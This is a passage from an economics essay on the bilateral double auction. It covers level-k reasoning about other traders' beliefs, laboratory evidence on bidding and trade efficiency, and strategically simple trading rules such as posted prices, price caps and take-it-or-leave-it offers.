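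| One level 1, one level 2 | 1/3 | 22% | 0.123 | 74% |
| Both level 2 | 1/6 | 35% | 0.154 | 93% |
| Linear equilibrium | 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |

Crawford reports gains of 1/24 for two level-1 traders and 11/72 for two level-2 traders. These look like slips, because averaging over the pairs that trade under the paper's conditions gives 1/12 and 25/162, which are the figures used in the table.

Two level-2 traders gain more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows in any equilibrium, because each wrongly expects to meet a level-1 trader, who would hold out for a better price. Each therefore concedes more than an equilibrium trader would.

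### How many steps do people take?

Crawford reports that people's first choices in an unfamiliar game mostly fit the lowest two or three levels. Crawford also cites two findings from similar games. Crawford and Iriberri showed in 2007 that the level-k model with a random level 0 explained people's first bids in sealed-bid auctions better than equilibrium did, with minor exceptions. Brocas and colleagues found in 2014 that the same model also explained how people bet in zero-sum games where equilibrium predicts no betting.

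Two or three steps of reasoning bring a seller close to the equilibrium ask in the uniform double auction, but they are not always enough in the two-price game. There the seller needs three steps in case 1, four in case 2 and five in case 3, counting the dominant offer as the first step. If the usual estimates carry over, many people could solve case 1 but few could solve case 3. They may not carry over, since a story about a lie that seemed to work could be easier to follow than an abstract game with the same structure.

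A level-1 seller with a cost of 20 is also indifferent between asking 40 and asking 80 in that game. She expects the buyer to bid at random and therefore to bid 80 half of the time, and at that probability both prices give her the same expected profit.

Shields and Xin (2014), in *Real Effects of Accounting Uniformity*, tested directly whether people reason about each other's beliefs. They recruited 96 participants, mostly undergraduates, and paired them at random in each round. The partners decided separately whether to invest in a project. Unless both invested, each kept 5. If both invested, one received 10 and the other received 3.2 for project A, 3 for project B or 2 for project C. The three projects were equally likely. Before deciding, each participant had a 50% chance of learning who would receive the 10.

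Participants who knew they would receive the smaller amount almost always stayed out, so a participant who did not know had to worry about meeting a better-informed partner. In project C, an uninformed participant's partner is also uninformed half the time, and if he invests, she gets 10 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 6. The other half of the time, he is informed and invests only if the 10 is his, so she gets either 2 or the 5 she keeps when he stays out, an average of 3.5. Investing is therefore worth at most 4.75 to her, less than the 5 she could keep. For projects A and B, investing is worth more than 5 if uninformed partners invest.

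In the main treatment, the two partners received different reports. One learned only whether the project was A, and the other learned only whether it was C. Both knew this. An uninformed participant can then reason as follows:

1. Someone who knows that the project is C should not invest.
2. Someone who knows only that it is B or C should not invest either, because if it is C, an uninformed partner will stay out. Investing is worth 4.75 on average.
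3. Someone who knows only that it is A or B should not invest, because if it is B, an uninformed partner will stay out for the reason in step 2. Investing is worth about 4.93.
4. Someone who knows that it is A should not invest, because the partner will stay out for the reason in step 3. Investing is worth 4.55.

As in the message game based on Rubinstein's, a doubt about one case spreads to every other case. If both partners received the same report, the doubt would not spread this way, because each would know what the other had learned. For comparison, Shields and Xin ran two other treatments in which both partners received the same report.

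The participants first played ten rounds in which they knew the project, then twenty with the less exact reports. The table gives the share of uninformed participants in the main treatment who invested.

| What the participant knew | Reached at step | Invested when the project was known | Invested with different reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project is C | 1 | 27% | 32% |
| Project is B or C | 2 | 35% | 24% |
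| Project is A or B | 3 | 48% | 38% |
| Project is A | 4 | 53% | 57% |

For the two middle rows, the third column averages each person's rates for the two projects. People who knew that the project was A invested as often as before, so nobody seems to have followed the argument to its end. Investment fell among people who knew only that the project was A or B. Shields and Xin conclude that participants reasoned about their partners' beliefs to a moderate depth, consistent with about two rounds of reasoning beyond the starting point.

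The evidence for that exact number is not strong. The fall from 35 to 24 percent among people who knew only that the project was B or C was not statistically significant, even though the argument applies to them first. About a third of those who knew it was C still invested, even though that choice loses money on average whatever uninformed partners do. Mistakes or a taste for risk therefore explain some of the choices. The comparison with the other treatments is more convincing, because participants with the same report invested at different rates depending on what their partners had been told. A simple dislike of vague reports cannot explain that difference.

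Investors outside the laboratory also respond to beliefs about beliefs. *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings* (Gorodnichenko and Yin, 2024) surveyed stock market investors and gave them information that changed their expectations. Investors who came to expect higher payoffs held more risky assets, but those who came to think that others expected higher payoffs held fewer. So they did not simply treat other people's optimism as a reason to be optimistic themselves. This shows that the second layer matters to them, but not whether much higher layers do.

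### Limited ability or low expectations?

A seller's ask alone doesn't show how far she can reason. If her cost is 0.25 and she asks 0.389, she behaves like a level-2 trader. She may be unable to reason any further, or she may be able to calculate the equilibrium but expect the buyer to bid like a level-1 trader, in which case 0.389 is her best ask.

The difference matters for predicting what she will do next. If she learned that the buyer was a game theorist, she would change her ask only if her expectations of him had been limiting her reasoning. Shields and Xin cite evidence for both explanations. In some experiments, people underestimated how strategically others behave, and in others they failed to consider the other side's perspective at all.

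Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked players what they expected their opponents to do and what they thought their opponents expected. In a centipede game, two players take turns either to stop the game or to let it continue. Standard theory predicts, by backward reasoning from the last turn, that the first player will stop at once, although in the usual version both could earn more by continuing for a while. In that version, Wang's subjects were less likely to maximise their own earnings, and less likely to believe that their opponents would, than in a version where the total to be shared stayed the same. Backward reasoning requires confidence in other players' rationality, and this confidence varied with the game, which a fixed limit on reasoning ability would not explain.

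In a double auction experiment reported in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, Possajennikov and Saran (2018) told some participants that they had a 25 percent chance of facing a computer that always offered its true cost or value. A strategic trader has more reason to hold out for a good price against such an opponent, but the participants did not do so to any significant extent. Perhaps they did not think about the computer's behaviour, or they may already have expected some of the people in the room to be honest, in which case the announcement gave them little new information.

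### What people offer in the double auction

In *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989), Radner and Schotter reported roughly straight-line offers from eight experiments. On the whole, the subjects also captured a large part of the gains from trade. Possajennikov and Saran list three later studies, published between 2002 and 2009, whose data also fit the linear equilibrium.

In *Reinforcement-Based Adaptive Learning in Asymmetric Two-Person Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1998), Rapoport, Daniel and Seale gave the buyer an information advantage in one condition and gave it to the seller in the other. Each subject bargained with the same partner for 50 rounds. The offers again agreed qualitatively with the linear equilibrium. The same researchers studied the advantage further in *The information advantage in two-person bargaining with incomplete information* (2001).

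Agreement in unequal conditions is better evidence than agreement in a single symmetric condition, because fewer simple rules are likely to fit both. But playing 50 rounds with the same partner differs greatly from a single meeting between strangers. A buyer who repeatedly bids low can teach the seller to ask for less, so his early bids may serve a purpose they would not have in a single round.

Neri (2015), in *Eliciting beliefs in continuous-choice games*, asked traders in a double auction experiment what they expected others in the market to bid. Because a bid can be any number in a range, Neri asked for a few probabilities and fitted a full distribution to each trader's answers. The stated beliefs differed from both the beliefs traders would hold in equilibrium and the actual pattern of bids. They explained the traders' own offers better than either the equilibrium beliefs or the actual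 bids did.

Neri's result suggests that traders form beliefs about offers and act on them, much as Kadane and Larkey recommended, but it does not show how they form those beliefs. A trader could estimate the likely bids by thinking about the buyer's beliefs, remembering past rounds, or guessing.

### Where equilibrium and low-level reasoning come apart

Possajennikov and Saran chose a version of the game in which every beneficial trade can take place in equilibrium. The seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90, each equally likely. In the only fully efficient equilibrium, a low-cost seller asks 30, a high-cost seller asks 70, a low-value buyer bids 30 and a high-value buyer bids 70. Every pair trades except a high-cost seller and a low-value buyer, who have nothing to gain from trading.

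The main part of the study had 272 participants, who each played 40 rounds. They changed roles every ten rounds and met a randomly chosen partner each round. After each round, they learned the outcome but not the other trader's cost or value. In two more sessions of 16 participants each, the traders talked face to face for three minutes before making their offers. The table shows the share of beneficial meetings that led to a trade when there were no computer traders.

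| Cost | Value | Gain from trade | Efficient equilibrium | Without conversation | With conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| 70 | 90 | 20 | 100% | 55% | 79% |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 100% | 44% | 62% |

With the three kinds of pair weighted equally, traders who could not talk captured about 73 percent of the possible gains, and this share changed little over the 40 rounds. Conversation raised it to 88 percent, mostly because some traders agreed on a price or told each other their true costs or values. Others misrepresented theirs even face to face, and some of those meetings ended without a trade.

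The efficient equilibrium in this version is fragile because it leaves low-value buyers and high-cost sellers with no profit. Possajennikov and Saran therefore ran a second version, with costs of 5 or 70 and values of 30 or 95, in which some efficient equilibria give every trader a profit. People traded more often when the gain was large (95 percent of the time), but still missed about half of the trades between low-cost sellers and low-value buyers. So the lack of profit does not fully explain why they failed to reach an efficient equilibrium.

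Asking participants to report their costs or values, rather than to name an ask or a bid, made some of them more honest. The rules and payoffs were the same under both descriptions, so no theory based on payoffs alone would predict a difference. The increase in honesty was too small to affect efficiency.

These results seem to contradict the earlier experiments, in which people did reach the most efficient equilibrium. Possajennikov and Saran offer an explanation. With uniform costs and values, suppose that 25 percent of sellers are at level 1 and 75 percent are at level 2. Their average ask is

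2C/3 + (1/4)(1/3) + (3/4)(2/9) = 2C/3 + 1/4,

which is the ask in the linear equilibrium, although none of the sellers makes it. The same mixture of buyers makes the equilibrium bid on average.

The amount of trade would not reveal the difference either. If such a mixture of buyers and sellers met at random and followed the level-1 and level-2 formulas, they would trade about 29 percent of the time and gain 0.138 on average, almost the same as in the linear equilibrium. The straight lines that Radner and Schotter observed do not show which kind of reasoning the traders used, because the level-1 and level-2 rules are also straight lines, with the same slope of 2/3 as the equilibrium.

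An experimenter would have to look at individual traders. For a seller with a cost of 0.25, the level-2 ask and the equilibrium ask differ by less than 0.03, so even a little randomness in people's offers would make the two asks hard to distinguish.

### Learning without reasoning

Experience could lead traders to equilibrium even if none of them thinks about beliefs. Suppose all traders start by expecting uniform offers between 0 and 1, and after each round they see all the offers and make the best reply to them in the next. In the first four rounds, the seller with a cost of 0.25 makes the asks of levels 1 to 4, because the best reply to the previous round's offers is the same ask that one more step of reasoning would give. After four rounds, she is within 0.003 of the equilibrium ask.

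This process settles quickly in the uniform game because each trader responds only weakly to a change in the other's offers. In the two-price game, it may not settle at all. Suppose everyone knows that C is 20 and V is 100, and the traders start with an ask of 80 and a bid of 40. If each matches the other's last offer, the next round has an ask of 40 and a bid of 80, and the round after that returns to the starting offers. They would keep swapping prices forever and trade only every second round.

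Real traders also learn from less information. Sellers in Possajennikov and Saran's experiment learned only what happened in their own meetings, and not why a sale had failed. Even so, traders moved their bids and asks towards the best reply to what they had seen so far.

Possajennikov and Saran tried to explain the whole pattern by simulating traders who learn in this way but sometimes choose a worse offer. These traders began with level-1 or level-2 behaviour, which resembled the participants' first choices. With reasonable settings, the simulations reproduced most of the changes over time in the experiment, as well as the lack of any clear response to the honest computers. A short chain of reasoning followed by noisy learning therefore describes these data better than the efficient equilibrium does.

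Practice does not always teach people the best offer. Li describes an experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) with second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, so a bidder needs no beliefs about the others. Yet many subjects bid far from their values, and prices were still far from the prediction after 30 rounds. A bidder who bids too much often wins at a profit anyway, so may not notice the mistake. In the double auction, a trader near the best offer has even less evidence of a mistake, because small errors cost so little.

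### Rules that need no beliefs

Traders might instead follow a simple rule, such as avoiding large regrets. A trader's regret is the difference between what the best offer would have earned, given the other trader's offer, and what the trader's actual offer earned. Shafer (2016), in *Robustness of the K-Double Auction Under Knightian Uncertainty*, studies traders who know which offers the other trader might make but attach no probabilities to them. These traders choose the offer that minimizes their largest possible regret.

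Consider a seller with a cost of C who asks a, when bids can be anything from 0 to 1. She can regret her ask in two ways:

- If the bid is just below her ask, she loses a sale that she could have made at a price of almost a. Her regret is almost a − C.
- If the bid is 1, she sells at (a + 1)/2 but could have sold at 1. Her regret is (1 − a)/2.

Raising the ask increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

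a − C = (1 − a)/2, and so a = 2C/3 + 1/3.

For a seller with a cost of 0.25, this gives an ask of 0.5 and a largest regret of 0.25, whether the ask is too high or too low. A buyer with a value of V who bids b could regret missing a trade by as much as V − b, or paying too much by as much as b/2. These are equal when the buyer bids 2V/3.

These are exactly the level-1 offers. A trader who makes them may have imagined a random opponent and calculated an expected payoff, or may have formed no belief about the opponent. Changing the price rule would not separate the two explanations, because both lead to an ask of (C + α)/(1 + α) when the ask has weight α in the price. Shafer credits Linhart and Radner (1989) with the result for two traders and shows that the offers stay the same however many buyers and sellers there are.

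Shafer also considers traders who know how costs and values are distributed but not how the others turn them into offers. Such a seller works out her largest regret for each possible buyer value, then chooses the ask that makes the average of these regrets smallest. This rule uses only a first-order belief. In the uniform case with two traders, Shafer's condition gives an ask of 6C/7 + 1/7 and a bid of 6V/7. A seller with a cost of 0.25 would ask about 0.357, which is closer to her cost than her ask at any level of reasoning in the first table.

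An even simpler habit is to ask for more than one's cost, or bid less than one's value, because that is how people bargain. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, subtitled "persistent bid shading and the play of dominated strategies", reviews experiments in which the organisers paid a bonus to encourage honest offers. It quotes an earlier study, which concluded that bonuses could not overcome the inclination to misrepresent in the short term at a reasonable cost. If people still misrepresent their costs and values when honesty would earn them more, at least part of what looks like strategic reasoning in the ordinary double auction may be habit.

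Neither a habit nor the rule of least regret fits all the evidence. Both leave out the trader's beliefs about the other trader's offers, which helped explain what people offered in Neri's experiment. A fixed rule also would not by itself produce the adjustments that Possajennikov and Saran observed over 40 rounds, though people could start with a simple rule and change their offers after seeing the results.

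### How an experiment could separate the explanations

When values are uniform between 0 and 1, honest bids are too, so a seller who expects buyers to bid honestly also asks the same price as a level-1 seller. The standard experiment therefore cannot distinguish between three ways of arriving at an ask of 2C/3 + 1/3.

A different distribution of values would help. Suppose low values are more common, with a density that falls in a straight line from its peak at V = 0 to zero at V = 1. Three quarters of buyers then have a value below 0.5. The table gives the ask of a seller who has a cost of 0.25 and knows this distribution.

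| How the seller chooses | Ask with uniform values | Ask with mostly low values |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible regret | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Best reply to random bids (level 1) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Best reply to honest bids | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Best reply to level-1 buyers (level 2) | 0.389 | 0.333 |

The first two rows are still the same, because neither method uses the probabilities of different values. The experimenter could separate them by limiting the permitted offers. Suppose traders may name only 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 or 1, and the seller's cost is 0.25. A level-1 seller considers each bid equally likely and asks 0.35. A seller who wants to limit her regret asks 1. She then forgoes at most 0.20 in profit, which happens if the buyer bids 0.45. With any lower ask, she could forgo more than that if the buyer bids 1.

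A test of whether inexperienced traders reason through these layers would have to use their first offers, made before they had seen any results. After several rounds, a seller who asks 0.4 may have calculated a reply to honest buyers, or she may have started at 0.5 and lowered her ask each time she failed to sell.

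## Which trading rules make beliefs about beliefs unnecessary?

The regress arises because each trader's offer affects the price. A rule can stop the regress by removing one trader's influence on the price. If α is 1, the price equals the ask, and the buyer's bid determines only whether he buys.

Suppose the buyer's value V is 0.7. If he bids 0.6, he misses profitable purchases at asks between 0.6 and 0.7. If he bids 0.8, he adds purchases at asks between 0.7 and 0.8, which lose him money. Neither bid changes what he pays in any other case. Bidding V is therefore dominant, and he does not have to think about the seller.

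The seller still has no dominant ask, but she can now predict the bid from her belief about V, as long as she is sure that the buyer is rational. If V is uniform between 0 and 1, an ask of a sells with probability 1 − a. Her expected payoff is (a − C)(1 − a), which is highest at

a = (1 + C)/2.

If her cost is 0.25, she asks 0.625. When α was 1/2, she also had to guess the highest bid, which depended on the asks the buyer expected. Now the highest bid equals the highest value.

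In the two-price game with α = 1, a buyer with a value of 100 gains from buying at either price, so bidding 80 is dominant. Bidding 40 is still dominant for a buyer with a value of 60. Suppose a seller with a cost of 20 believes that V = 100 with probability p. She earns 20 for certain if she asks 40 and 60p on average if she asks 80, so she should ask 80 when p is above 1/3. The sellers in cases 1 to 4 are all sure that V = 100, so they should all ask 80, whatever they think the buyer believes. With α = 1/2, their best asks were 80, 40, 80 and 40.

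Beliefs about beliefs can still matter when α is close to 1. If α is 0.9, a high-value buyer who faces an ask of 40 pays 44 if he bids 80 and 40 if he bids 40. The buyer in case 2 is sure that the seller will ask 40, so he still bids 40 to save the extra 4. The seller should therefore still ask 40, and she earns 20 instead of 60.

### What makes a rule strategically simple

Börgers and Li call a rule strategically simple if first-order beliefs, together with certainty that the other trader is rational, are enough to find a best offer. Their definition amounts to a test with four steps:

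1. For each cost and each value, find the offers that are not dominated.
2. Take a trader's first-order belief and list every compatible belief about the other's offers, using only the offers found in step 1.
3. For each compatible belief, find the offers with the highest expected payoff.
4. Check whether some offer is on all of these lists.

The rule is strategically simple if the answer in step 4 is yes for every trader, every cost or value, and every first-order belief under consideration.

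The two-price game with α = 1/2 fails this test. A buyer with a value of 100 has two undominated bids, and for a seller with a cost of 20 no single ask is best against both. With α = 1, the buyer has only one undominated bid at each value, so the seller's first-order belief determines the seller's belief about bids, and any ask that is best against that belief passes.

The result of the test depends on which first-order beliefs it covers. Suppose it covers only sellers who think V is probably 60 and buyers who think C is probably 60. Then the low-cost seller should ask 40 and the high-value buyer should bid 80 under every compatible belief, so the two-price game passes even with α = 1/2. A designer who knew that all traders held such beliefs would not need to change the rule.

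### Why one side has to propose the price

Few rules pass the test when it covers all first-order beliefs. Börgers and Li proved that every strategically simple rule for bilateral trade is equivalent to a two-stage procedure. One trader picks a price from a set the designer permits, or declines to trade. The other trader then accepts or refuses that price. The double auctions with α = 1, where the seller proposes the price, and α = 0, where the buyer does, belong to this family.

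The theorem assumes finite lists of prices, costs and values, and it requires that each trader be able to prevent a trade. It also allows traders to have any attitude to risk, so a rule has to work for cautious and adventurous traders alike. Börgers and Li point out that this condition excludes the common assumption that everyone is risk-neutral, and that they had found no useful results for such narrower cases. The theorem therefore does not rule out further simple rules for the risk-neutral traders considered here.

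The proof fixes the seller's cost and the buyer's value and keeps only the offers that are undominated for them. Suppose the seller has two asks left. As her first-order belief changes, her best ask must at some point switch from one to the other, and at that point the two are equally good. If the advantage of one ask over the other depended on which of his remaining bids the buyer made, a slight change in her guess about his bid could make either ask better, so neither would be best under all compatible beliefs. The advantage therefore cannot depend on his bid. Since this must hold for every attitude to risk, either his choice among the remaining bids or her choice among the remaining asks has no effect on the outcome.

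So for each cost and value, one trader alone determines the outcome. Börgers and Li call this trader a local dictator. If the same trader is the local dictator for every cost and value, the other has only one undominated offer in each case and just responds. The dictator could offer the other trader a choice of several prices, but one is enough, because a buyer would always take the lowest and a seller the highest.

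The last case to exclude is a rule under which the seller is the only dictator for some pairs and the buyer for others. Börgers and Li show that the seller would have to dictate for a pair with a high cost and a high value, and the buyer for a pair with a low cost and a low value. The low-cost seller and the high-value buyer would always trade at one particular price, while the high-cost seller and the low-value buyer would never trade. But that price would also have to be acceptable to the high-cost seller and the low-value buyer, so the buyer would have an undominated offer that led to a trade between them, contradicting the conclusion that they never trade.

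### Price caps and posted prices

The designer can still choose which prices to permit. In Börgers and Li's example of a price cap, the seller may propose any price up to the cap or refuse to trade, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer's decision is easy, and the seller, like a monopolist facing a price ceiling, needs only a belief about V to make the best choice.

Neither trader needs any beliefs about the other under a posted price, where the designer sets a single price and the two trade at it if both agree. The seller should agree if the price is above her cost, and the buyer if it is below his value, whatever the other does. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only rules that give both traders a dominant strategy when trade is voluntary and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. The designer may draw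 the price at random, but it cannot depend on the traders' offers.

Roughly, if a seller could report a different cost and get a higher price from a sale that was sure to happen, she would do so, and honest reporting would not be dominant. So as long as the sale goes through, the price she receives cannot depend on her report. By the same argument, the price the buyer pays cannot depend on his. Since he pays exactly what she receives, neither report can affect the price.

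The result extends beyond one seller, one buyer and one object. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, prove a version for several goods that covers rules without random draws. Yoon (2021), in *Robust double auction mechanisms*, reaches a similar conclusion for many buyers and sellers under extra assumptions. When costs and values come from a finite list, as in the two-price game, the conclusion needs an extra condition. *Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* proves it for rules with a property called allocation maximality.

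Relaxing the requirement about money makes more rules possible. For instance, an outsider could arrange a trade whenever V exceeds C, charge the buyer C and pay the seller V. Honest reporting is dominant for both, because neither trader's report affects their own price. But the outsider loses V − C on every trade. In *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, Schwartz and Wen (2018) instead allow a surplus but no subsidy, and they find a rule with larger expected gains than any posted price.

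A price cap leads to at least as much trade as a posted price at the same level. Suppose a seller and a buyer would trade at a posted price of 80. Under a cap of 80, the seller proposes 80 or less, and the buyer still accepts. If the seller proposes less than 80, some buyers with lower values also accept.

The two-price game shows how much this can matter. Suppose costs of 20 and 60 are equally likely, and 80 percent of buyers have a value of 60, independently of the cost. A posted price of 80 yields expected gains of 12 because only high-value buyers accept it, while a posted price of 40 yields 24 because only low-cost sellers accept it. Under a cap of 80, a high-cost seller proposes 80, and a low-cost seller proposes 40 because the probability that the buyer's value is 100 is below 1/3. Every beneficial trade takes place, and the expected gains are 28.

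Lowering the cap stops low-cost sellers from holding out for a high price, but it also excludes high-cost sellers. Suppose instead that half of the buyers have a value of 60 and only a tenth of the sellers have a cost of 60. Under a cap of 80, low-cost sellers propose 80, and the expected gains are 38. A cap of 40 raises the expected gains to 54, even though high-cost sellers no longer trade.

### How much simplicity costs

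We can compare these rules with the linear equilibrium of the double auction. When costs and values are uniform between 0 and 1, that equilibrium yields expected gains of 9/64, the most any rule can achieve in equilibrium without a subsidy.

When the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a seller with cost C has an expected profit of ((1 − C)/2)², which averages 1/12 over all costs. The buyer's expected gain is half that, 1/24, so their combined expected gain is 1/8. The best posted price, 1/2, gives the same total, as does any cap of at least 1/2 on the seller's price.

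| Rule | Chance of a trade | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of 1/2 | 25% | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Price cap of 3/4 | 25% | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| Seller's take-it-or-leave-it offer | 25% | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Double auction, linear equilibrium | 28% | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

The totals are equal because the average chance of a sale over all sellers equals the profit of a seller with no cost. This follows from the same adding-up as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof, since a seller with a cost of 1 earns nothing. At a price of x, a seller with no cost earns x(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only when x is 1/2. So the traders make a deal 25 percent of the time under any set of permitted prices that includes 1/2, and less often under any other set.

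The gain per trade averages 1/2 under all these rules, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's condition on the average difference between V and C holds with equality whenever the seller with the highest cost and the buyer with the lowest value earn nothing. The expected gains are therefore half the probability of trade. The same reasoning applies when the buyer proposes, so no rule in Börgers and Li's family can yield expected gains of more than 1/8 here. That is 75 percent of the gains from all beneficial trades, compared with 84 percent in the linear equilibrium. Crawford compares the best posted price with the linear equilibrium and calls the loss from using the simpler rule "seemingly modest".

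The linear equilibrium is also a demanding standard, because the double auction has many worse equilibria and traders may not be in equilibrium. Two level-1 traders gain only 0.083 on average in the double auction, less than they would at a posted price of 1/2. Two level-2 traders gain 0.154, more than they would at that posted price.

The calculation for take-it-or-leave-it offers assumes that sellers have correct beliefs about V. If they all believed V was uniform up to 1.5, they would ask (1.5 + C)/2, and the expected gains would fall from 0.125 to 0.047. A price cap of 1/2 would prevent this loss, because every seller with a cost below 1/2 would ask exactly 1/2 and the expected gains would stay at 0.125.

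### What the designer has to know

A posted price and a seller's take-it-or-leave-it offer yield the same expected gains when costs and values are both uniform, but the gains can differ under other distributions. Suppose costs are still uniform, but values follow the earlier distribution, whose density falls in a straight line to zero at V = 1. The best posted price is then about 0.366, which yields expected gains of 0.058. A designer who wrongly expected uniform values and posted 0.5 would achieve only 0.052. A seller who knows the distribution and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer asks (1 + 2C)/3, which yields 0.062. The most any rule could achieve in equilibrium is 0.069.

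In this example, letting the seller make an offer does better than any posted price, and the designer does not need to know how values are distributed. The seller does need to know this, but she may be better informed than the designer.

Robert Wilson raised this kind of dependence as a general concern in 1987. In a passage that Li quotes, Wilson described the analysis of "trading rules that presumably are really common knowledge". Traders can all know the rules because somebody announces them, but they are much less likely to have common knowledge of a probability distribution. A rule that works only if they do is hard to use in practice. Myerson and Satterthwaite's best rule has this weakness, because the designer must calculate it from the distributions of C and V. A designer can set up the double auction without that calculation, but the traders must still use the distributions to find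 an equilibrium.

Posted prices largely meet Wilson's concern. Once the price is fixed, nobody's beliefs matter, but a designer who wants to pick the best price still needs to know how costs and values are distributed. Crawford describes how Čopič and Ponsatí avoid this requirement. In their continuous double auction, the auctioneer reveals the traders' offers only once they are compatible. This procedure can produce the outcome of any posted price, and the designer does not need to know the distributions.

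Bergemann and Morris formalized Wilson's concern in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) by asking which outcomes a designer can achieve without assuming anything about the traders' belief hierarchies. Börgers and Li place their approach between this one and the standard theory. They let the outcome depend on first-order beliefs but not on higher-order beliefs. A seller may therefore propose a higher price if she thinks that V is high, but she has no reason to act on a belief that the buyer has seen her old accounts.

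### Rules for traders at different levels

Börgers and Li do not specify which undominated offer a trader expects when there are several. The level-k model determines this expectation by starting from a particular naive assumption about the other side, so a designer who trusts the model can look for rules that suit level-k traders.

Crawford considers rules under which traders report their costs and values to a mediator and honest reporting is best for traders at every level above 0. With uniform costs and values, the mediated version of the linear equilibrium is such a rule. The traders exchange the object if the reported value exceeds the reported cost by at least 1/4, at the price they would have reached in the linear equilibrium. A level-1 seller expects the buyer's report to be uniformly random, which is also how honest reports are distributed, so she has the same reason to be honest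 as a seller in equilibrium. Level-2 traders expect honest reports, so they are honest too, and the same reasoning applies at all higher levels.

This changes what the traders earn. In the ordinary double auction, a level-1 seller with a cost of 0.25 asks 0.5. Under the mediated rule she reports 0.25, and the mediator in effect asks 0.417 for her. Two level-1 traders gain 9/64 on average under the mediated rule instead of 1/12, but two level-2 traders lose the extra gains that their mistaken beliefs brought them. The two rules are equivalent in equilibrium but not for level-k traders, so a designer can't assume that the mediated version of a rule leads to the same outcomes.

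When values are not uniform, the mediated rule no longer makes honesty best for every seller. Suppose low values are more common, as in the earlier example. A level-1 seller still expects uniform reports and reports her cost of 0.25 honestly. A level-2 seller with the same cost expects honest reports from buyers who mostly have low values, so her best report is 0.15. A rule that made honesty best for her would generally not do so for the level-1 seller.

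Crawford proves that this conflict leaves only posted prices, possibly drawn at random, for almost all distributions of costs and values. The result assumes that the designer cannot observe traders' levels and that the population includes level 1 and at least one higher level. Among these rules, a single well-chosen price yields the largest expected gains. Economists who study robust rules often require dominant strategies as an assumption, but in Crawford's model the requirement follows from the designer's uncertainty about how traders think.

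The designer might also accept dishonest reports. In one of Crawford's examples, the double auction permits no bid above 3/4 and no ask below 1/4. If level-1 traders then expect offers spread uniformly over the permitted range, they make the same offers as in the linear equilibrium, and two such traders gain 9/64. The rule would be easy to run, but Crawford knows of no evidence that people adjust their naive expectations about the other trader in this way.

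### Can mistaken beliefs make every beneficial trade possible?

Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem assumes equilibrium, and two papers on level-k traders reach opposite conclusions about whether the impossibility remains without it. As Crawford explains, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019) require a rule to treat traders of all levels equally and produce the same outcome whatever their levels. No rule can then guarantee every beneficial trade. Kneeland (2018) lets traders report their levels along with their costs and values, and the outcome can depend on the levels. In a setting close to Myerson and Satterthwaite's, every beneficial trade is then possible.

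*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini 2023) explains why the requirement of a single outcome matters. In the double auction, two level-1 traders trade when V is at least C + 1/2, so a buyer with a value of 0.5 almost never buys. He would do better to bid like a buyer with a value of 0.75, but he does not see this because he misjudges the seller's asks. So if both traders are certain to be at level 1, the double auction produces outcomes under which some traders would gain by imitating others, which no rule could do in equilibrium.

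Now suppose that the traders may also be at level 2. If C is 0.25 and V is 0.6, two level-2 traders make a deal and two level-1 traders do not, so the outcome no longer depends only on cost and value. Suppose a designer requires that it does. A level-2 buyer correctly predicts how a level-1 seller behaves, so he would notice any gain from imitating a buyer with a different value. The outcome must therefore give him no such gain. Since the outcome is the same at all levels, it gives nobody such a gain, and the impossibility theorem applies again.

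Rubbini proves that this argument extends beyond the level-k model to any theory of behaviour that allows, for each trader, at least one pattern of behaviour under which that trader would not gain by imitating a different type. Equilibrium, rationalizability and level-k models that include level 2 all meet this condition. Some theories do not, such as those in which people systematically overlook how others' actions depend on private information.

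If the designer accepts several outcomes for the same cost and value, the seller can expect one and the buyer another. These different expectations can give both traders a reason to be honest, even if no single outcome would. Kneeland's positive result uses this freedom, but it depends on traders continuing to hold expectations that cannot all be correct. It is therefore less suitable for people who trade often enough to learn.

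### People can miss a dominant strategy

A rule is not simple in practice if people fail to see their best offer, as many bidders did in the second-price auction experiment. Li reports similar mistakes when more is at stake. The programme that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals advises applicants to rank jobs honestly, which is, for all practical purposes, the best strategy under its procedure. In a survey, 17 percent of applicants said they had not ranked honestly.

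Part of the difficulty is that people have to compare their options case by case. In the double auction with α = 1, a buyer who bids before he sees the ask may earn nothing by bidding his value if the ask is high, while a lower bid may earn him a profit if the ask is low. To see that bidding his value is still best, he has to go through the possible asks. If the seller names her price first and he then says yes or no, he only has to compare that price with his value. The two procedures are the same in theory, but in the second he doesn't have to think about asks he has not seen.

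Li calls a strategy like this "obviously dominant" because its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of doing something else. Auction experiments suggest that this property matters. Kagel, Harstad and Levin also ran ascending auctions, where bidders only decide whether to stay in as the price rises. The price matched the theoretical prediction in 76 percent of these auctions, compared with at most 20 percent of the second-price auctions, which are equivalent in theory. A designer should therefore let the buyer respond to a visible price, and a posted price lets both traders do so.

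The seller who proposes a price has a harder task, since she must weigh a higher price against a lower chance of selling. Börgers and Li accept that people may not find the best choice under a strategically simple rule on their own. They argue that a designer can explain the reasoning simply and persuasively, and they suggest an experiment to compare how well people understand and accept such explanations under different rules. If the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the designer could explain that the buyer will accept any price below his value, so she should think only about what the object is worth to him. No equally short advice would help her in the double auction with α = 1/2.

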